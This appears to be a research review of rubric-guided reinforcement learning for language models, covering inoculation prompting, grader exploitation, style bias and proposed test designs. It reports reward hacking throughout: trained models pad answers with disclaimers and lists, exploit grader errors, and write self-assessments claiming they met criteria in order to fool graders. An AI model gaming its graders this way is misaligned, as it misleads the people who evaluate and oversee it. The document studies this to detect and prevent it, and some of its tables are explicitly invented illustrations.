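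With the first inoculation prompt present, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from zero to 90% across models. When a second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, was used instead, the persona returned only under wording very close to the original.

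Dubiński and colleagues also tried a setup closer to reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of imitating answers from elsewhere. It wrote deliberately wrong replies to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, and they trained it on those replies under the same prompt. They then asked it unrelated questions to see whether it had become misaligned more broadly. When the questions included the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's replies. Prompts that were only similar to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Learning from its own replies also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

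*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity just before it answered under the training prompt and under other prompts. The closer a prompt's activity was to the training prompt's, the more of the unwanted trait returned. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

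One proposed remedy is to mix examples of good behavior into the training data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) pairs these examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the inoculation prompt, and reports that fewer prompts then bring the trait back.

The equivalent for rubrics would be a user who sends a list of requirements. A model updated with criteria in its prompt might answer ordinary questions plainly but return to headings and long lists when a request resembles its training prompts. This is an inference, since these experiments all used prompts designed to produce strange or harmful behavior.

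### From bad prompts to ordinary guidance

An ordinary rubric mostly asks for things the developer wants the model to keep. RuscaRL and RISE-RL update under the natural prompt, without the rubric, so that asking a sick user about other symptoms becomes a habit. Putting a heading over every paragraph can also become a habit this way, and the filter won't prevent it if the grader rewards headings or doesn't penalize them. Updating under the guided prompt would make both habits less likely to form.

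RuscaRL's results fit this account for the useful behavior, since the model did far better on HealthBench-500 with the natural-prompt update than with the guided one. Nobody appears to have compared the headings, length or stock phrases in the two models' answers. A direct test would repeat Azarbal and colleagues' experiment with an ordinary rubric, training two copies on the same filtered answers, one with the criteria in the prompt and one without, and then comparing how both write without the criteria in the prompt.

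The inoculation results also suggest a way to separate the two kinds of behavior. A developer could train on the guided answers after replacing the criteria in the prompt with a line that asks only for the unwanted habit, such as "Use many headings". If Tan and colleagues' result with Spanish and capitals carries over, the trained model would ask about symptoms by default and use many headings only when the prompt included that line. The developer would have to know about the habit in advance, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limit of the method. In their experiments on code and online arguments, the method also seemed to become less effective with longer training, possibly because the model's interpretation of the request gradually changed.

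## Testing the trained model for rubric, formatting and style bias

RuscaRL and most other methods that show a model a rubric also use that rubric to reward it. If the trained model starts answering every health question with headings, a long list of causes and a disclaimer, the habit could have come from seeing the rubric or from being rewarded by it.

The reward can produce such habits without any guidance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score into three parts:

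score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything the grader favors that doesn't improve the answer, such as length, flattery or a claim in the answer that it meets the requirements. Reward hacking means that training increases these features instead of quality. The notes that two models added to their gladiator stories are probably an example, and one of those models had no guidance.

### Rubric reward with no guidance

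In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using the rubric only to compute the reward. They never put it in the model's prompt during training, so guidance can't explain the changes they found. In each subject, they trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with gpt-oss-120b, which is more accurate and more expensive.

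Three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Using several model families makes it less likely that the judges share the training grader's blind spots. Doctors or scientists had labeled about 3,200 criteria in each subject, and the judges agreed with these experts roughly as well as human graders agree with one another. But gpt-oss-120b did about equally well on this test, so the judges aren't necessarily right when they reject a criterion that it credited.

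To measure hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the model's answers every 25 steps and listed the criteria that the training grader newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three judges reject. For example, if the grader newly credits the emergency (9 points), the list of causes (6) and the request for context (5) in the rubric about nausea, and all three judges reject only the last, the rate is 5/20, or 25%.

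| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for things that none of the judges could find in the answer. The rate rose by about 25 points for the larger 14B and 32B models too.

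The graders' mistakes followed three patterns. If a criterion requires the answer to ask about fever and pregnancy, a grader might credit an answer that asks only about fever. Partial matches like this made up 36% of the 53,447 cases. A grader might also infer the question from a remark about ruling out an infection (35%), or accept a question about the patient's general health as close enough (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in almost the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help with either grader, though the study didn't test this.

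Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics the models had not trained on, support the judges' view. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this drop as a quarter of the gain, but it is about a fifth according to their own scores. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the score reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6.

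### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A more accurate grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

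Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The overall rating fell in all four runs, though by much less with the better grader, gpt-oss-120b. In the comparison across runs, it fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with gpt-oss-120b, and by 2.26 and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini.

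The judges' instructions account for some of this. The judges were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training produces. Judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

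The loss of accuracy is harder to explain away. Rezaei and colleagues, a team with most of the same members, counted false claims after GRPO, and their results also suggest a loss of accuracy. However, both results depend on language models as fact-checkers.

### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' structure causes the decline. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions by what the grader has to check. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The table gives the share of each type that the model met before and after training:

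| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

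Safety disclaimers increased the most. They are among the easiest criteria to meet, since one standard sentence is often enough. But the judges' safety rating fell slightly. The model had learned to include disclaimers without, in the judges' opinion, giving safer advice.

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Scores on the style and communication criteria rose by only 5.7 points, so those criteria probably aren't the main reason the answers changed. Most of the rubrics' weight is on content, and a longer answer has more chances to include the content that earns points.

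To check the link with length, the researchers compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, because hard questions have both lower rubric scores and more errors, which would have distorted a comparison across questions. When an answer met more presence criteria than usual for its question, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). This suggests that errors increased because the model was making more claims rather than because each claim was less reliable. Meeting more absence criteria was not linked to length.

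These are correlations, and the study includes no training run with a different balance of criteria. HealthBench's own rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, but that comparison changes the questions as well as the rubrics. Training on rubrics with more penalties would be a better test.

### The self-internalization gap

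Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in its prompt:

1. Put the rubric in the prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log probability that the model gives each token, with the rubric still in the prompt.
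3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the answers.

Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.8 with the rubric and 0.6 without it. The gap is log(0.6 / 0.8), or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.13. A gap near zero means that the model is about as likely to write the same answers without the rubric as with it. This measure is hint reliance per token with the sign reversed, except that HiLL averages only over correct answers and this measure averages over all answers.

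In each run, the gap rose and fell with the judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. When gpt-oss-120b was the training grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped closing or reversed partway through, around when the judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

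A closing gap isn't evidence that guidance had any effect on the trained model, though, because the gap closed in runs where the model never had a rubric in its prompt during training. Rubric reward alone can lead a model to write more as if it had read the criteria.

The measure also can't separate content from style. If the model opens its answers with a heading when it sees the rubric, learning to do so without the rubric will also narrow the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues show that length can't explain the difference between graders. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 2.8 times as long with gpt-oss-120b, yet the gap closed more steadily with gpt-oss-120b. This comparison doesn't show how much of the narrowing within each run comes from style. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric ended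 up preferring the untrained model. The gap can be used to detect a model exploiting its grader's mistakes, but not flaws in the rubric itself.

Models trained with guidance would be even harder to assess this way. RISE-RL's guidance loss directly raises the probability of guided answers under the natural prompt, which is almost exactly what the gap measures. The gap should therefore narrow whether or not the answers improve.

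### What RuscaRL's benchmarks say about guidance

RuscaRL's gains on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct look suspiciously uneven, at 33.0 points on HealthBench-500 and 1.7 on the multiple-choice MedQA. The runs that Zhou and colleagues did with rubric reward alone make it possible to split each gain in two:

| | Gain from rubric reward alone | Further change with RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-500 | +28.6 | +4.4 |
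| LLMEval-Med | +8.5 | +8.8 |
| MedQA | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| MedMCQA | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| WritingBench | +8.5 | +2.4 |
| Creative Writing | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| IFEval | +4.1 | +0.2 |
| IFBench | +2.5 | +1.7 |

The four medical scores come from models trained on health conversations. The writing scores and the scores for following instructions (IFEval and IFBench) come from models trained on those tasks.

Training with the reward alone, without guidance, produces the same imbalance (28.6 points against 0.5), so guidance isn't the main cause. The imbalance doesn't prove hacking either, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure whether a model has become better at asking a patient for context.

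Some of the further gain on HealthBench-500 may not require the rubric in the prompt. RL-Plus, a general method for encouraging exploration, scored 1.6 points higher than rubric reward alone on that benchmark and 1.1 points higher on WritingBench. On LLMEval-Med, it gained only 1.7 points, compared with 8.8 for RuscaRL.

The table doesn't help explain the health-only model's losses on IFEval and creative writing, because the table's scores on those tests come from other models.

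Keeping the whole rubric in the prompt throughout training may harm a model's style. Qwen2.5-7B's creative writing score fell from 30.3 to 25.7 with this permanent guidance, but rose to 33.8 with rubric reward alone and to 34.8 with RuscaRL. The effect may depend on the model, since the instruction-tuned version scored only half a point lower with permanent guidance than with the reward alone.

If guidance taught the model a fixed template, its answers to the same question should become more alike. Zhou and colleagues tracked this on health conversations using Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, and a measure of distance in meaning. Under RuscaRL, variety rose early and then declined slowly. Under rubric reward alone, it fell faster, especially in meaning. The early rise is unsurprising because the prompts in a group contain different criteria. The later results are better evidence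 because both runs use only natural prompts by then. However, neither measure counts formatting, so eight answers that discuss different causes of nausea could score as varied even if they all have the same headings.

### Coherence, style and variety in RISE-RL

Hou and colleagues looked at style more directly by scoring creative writing by Qwen3-4B in five broad areas of quality, including coherence and style. To measure variety, they had a judge read six answers to the same prompt together and rate the set in five ways, and they repeated this with the answers in three random orders. They report each result as a percentage change from the untrained model, so a rise from 5.00 to 5.29 would be a gain of 5.8%.

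Training with the rubric reward alone lowered coherence and style. RISE-RL raised all five quality scores and increased variety by 5.8%. This suggests that the reward harmed the writing and that RISE-RL's selective guidance more than offset the harm.

An overall score would have hidden the harm. On CreativeWriting-V3, rubric reward alone raised the same model's score from 40.3 to 43.3.

The comparison can't show whether RISE-RL's criteria, filter, separate loss or extra answers helped. A judge's rating of style in fiction also doesn't measure how many headings or bullet points a model uses in ordinary answers. A model can write more coherent stories and still add notes about the requirements it has met.

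### How exemplars change word choice

ICPO rewards only a correct final answer, so it avoids the confound between guidance and reward. If a model trained with ICPO writes differently from one trained with GRPO on the same questions, the exemplars are a likely cause.

Huang and colleagues measured such differences with token-rank shift. They replayed the trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems through the original model, one token at a time, and recorded where each token stood in the original model's ranking of possible next tokens. A token counts as shifted if it ranks below third. For example, if the original model's top three continuations of "We can" are "use", "write" and "solve", and the trained model wrote "factor", then "factor" counts as shifted. They then divided each answer into 100 equal parts and calculated the share of shifted tokens in each part.

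GRPO and ICPO had similar shares of shifted tokens over the first 60% of an answer. After that, the share dropped steeply for GRPO, so its later text was close to what the original model would have written. The share dropped more slowly for ICPO, and ICPO with the bonus for guided answers had the most shifted tokens near the end. Huang and colleagues interpret this as continued exploration. But the shifted tokens could belong to a different method, an extra check of the result or a closing sentence in the style of the exemplars, and a token's rank can't distinguish between these.

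They also compared perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. On MATH-500, ICPO gave lower perplexity than GRPO, and the bonus widened the difference. Doubling the number of natural rollouts had no such effect. Since ICPO's exemplars come from the MATH training set, the researchers conclude that the model moved toward the exemplars' way of reasoning. The comparison with a model trained without exemplars makes this fairly direct evidence of inheritance. However, MATH solutions have a recognizable style as well as recognizable methods, and perplexity reflects both.

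Huang and colleagues report no measurements of answer length, markdown, headings or copied phrases. Their run with exemplars that solved problems by writing short programs would be well suited to testing for this kind of bias. If models inherit the form of their exemplars, the model from that run should include more code in its answers to natural prompts, but the paper reports only its accuracy.

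Copied phrases are also easy to look for, provided that the test allows for phrases that all mathematical writing shares. A researcher could set aside half of the exemplars before training and later check how many of the model's five-word sequences occur in each half. If 12% occur in the half used for training and 11% in the other, only about one point is likely to be copying. (These figures are invented.)

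### Using rubrics to set a style on purpose

Developers can also deliberately change a model's style through the reward. The Rubicon models, from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), were trained with rubrics meant to make their answers more expressive and less like typical AI writing. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who noticed models writing long assessments of their own answers to fool graders and proposed rubric criteria to discourage this.

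The same technique could help separate the effects of guidance from those of reward. A researcher could add "ends with a question" to the rubric in the model's prompt but not to the grader's copy, and "begins with a one-sentence answer" to the grader's copy but not to the prompt. If, after the guidance is withdrawn, the model ends its answers to natural prompts with questions more often than a model trained without guidance, it must have picked up the habit from guided answers, since the grader had no criterion for it. The test takes little effort, but it covers only habits that the researcher has chosen in advance.

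### A test with four kinds of training

A broader test would vary the reward and the guidance separately. It has four arms, meaning four versions of the training that start from the same model and use the same questions. Two use rubric reward and two use an independent reward, and in each pair one model is shown the rubric during training and the other isn't. The table gives invented results for the share of answers to natural prompts that use bullet lists:

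| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward | 62% | 70% |
| Independent reward | 30% | 41% |

Guidance adds 8 points under the rubric reward and 11 under the independent reward. Switching from the independent reward to the rubric reward adds 32 points without guidance and 29 with it. In this example, guidance and the rubric reward both cause bullet lists, but the reward has about three times the effect.

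A study of RuscaRL or RISE-RL that includes a run with rubric reward alone fills in only the top row, which shows that guidance added 8 points but not how. Guided answers might contain more lists because the model has just read one, and the grader might then reward those lists. The bottom row removes the rubric from the scoring. Its figures are 30% and 41%, so the model keeps the habit of writing more lists even when its score doesn't depend on the rubric. If they had been 30% and 31%, guidance would have had little effect unless the rubric reward reinforced the lists.

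The independent reward must not depend on the rubric, but it can be biased. For science questions with a definite answer, a program can check the result. For health questions, a judge can compare whole answers without the rubric, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. If that judge is biased toward bullet lists, both figures in the bottom row will probably rise, but the difference between them will still be informative.

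Some methods need changes to fit this design. RISE-RL uses rubric scores to choose which criteria to show and which guided answers to keep, so the rubric would still shape what the model learns if only the GRPO reward were replaced. In the bottom row, RISE-RL should therefore select criteria at random and use the independent reward to filter guided answers.

### Making the comparison fair

All four models should be tested on natural prompts, without any system prompt or template from training. These could bring back habits that a model shows only under its training prompt, as happened in the inoculation experiments. The test questions and rubrics should also be new to the models, and preferably written by different people than the training ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did this by training on one collection of rubrics and testing on HealthBench.

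*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar routine. Every 20 steps, both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the model's answers to unfamiliar questions. The share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects indicates how far the model has adapted to the training judge. The routine also tracks the reward on familiar questions, because a model may adapt less to the judge simply by learning less. The four arms need the same check, since guidance that slows learning could appear to prevent bias.

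Length needs a separate check. Suppose 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones use bullet lists, whether or not the model trained with guidance. If guidance raises the share of long answers from 55% to 75%, the share of all answers with lists rises from 62% to 70%. This accounts for the whole difference in the top row of the table, even though the model is no more likely to use a list in an answer of a given length. Comparing answers of similar length would reveal this. But the guidance may have caused the extra length, so a study should report the figures with and without this adjustment.

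Each arm also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting. Suppose bullet use varies between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 4 points. With three runs per arm, the 8-point difference in the top row has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it could still be chance. Averaging the two rows uses all twelve runs and gives a difference of 9.5 points with a standard error of about 2.3, which is much more convincing evidence that guidance has an effect.

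The arms should also use the same amount of computation. RISE-RL's comparison on writing is a good example, because Hou and colleagues matched the budget both by training time and by number of sampled answers. When they matched the number of answers, RISE-RL scored 1.8 points higher than rubric reward alone. If guidance doubles the number of answers for the first 80 of 500 steps, the unguided arm needs 1 + 80/500 = 1.16 times as many answers as usual.

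Giving the unguided models more training steps could distort a test of style. Answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run kept getting longer as training continued, so 580 steps of rubric reward might produce more bullet lists than 500, with or without guidance. It would be better to keep 500 steps and use the extra computation to generate about nine answers per question instead of eight.
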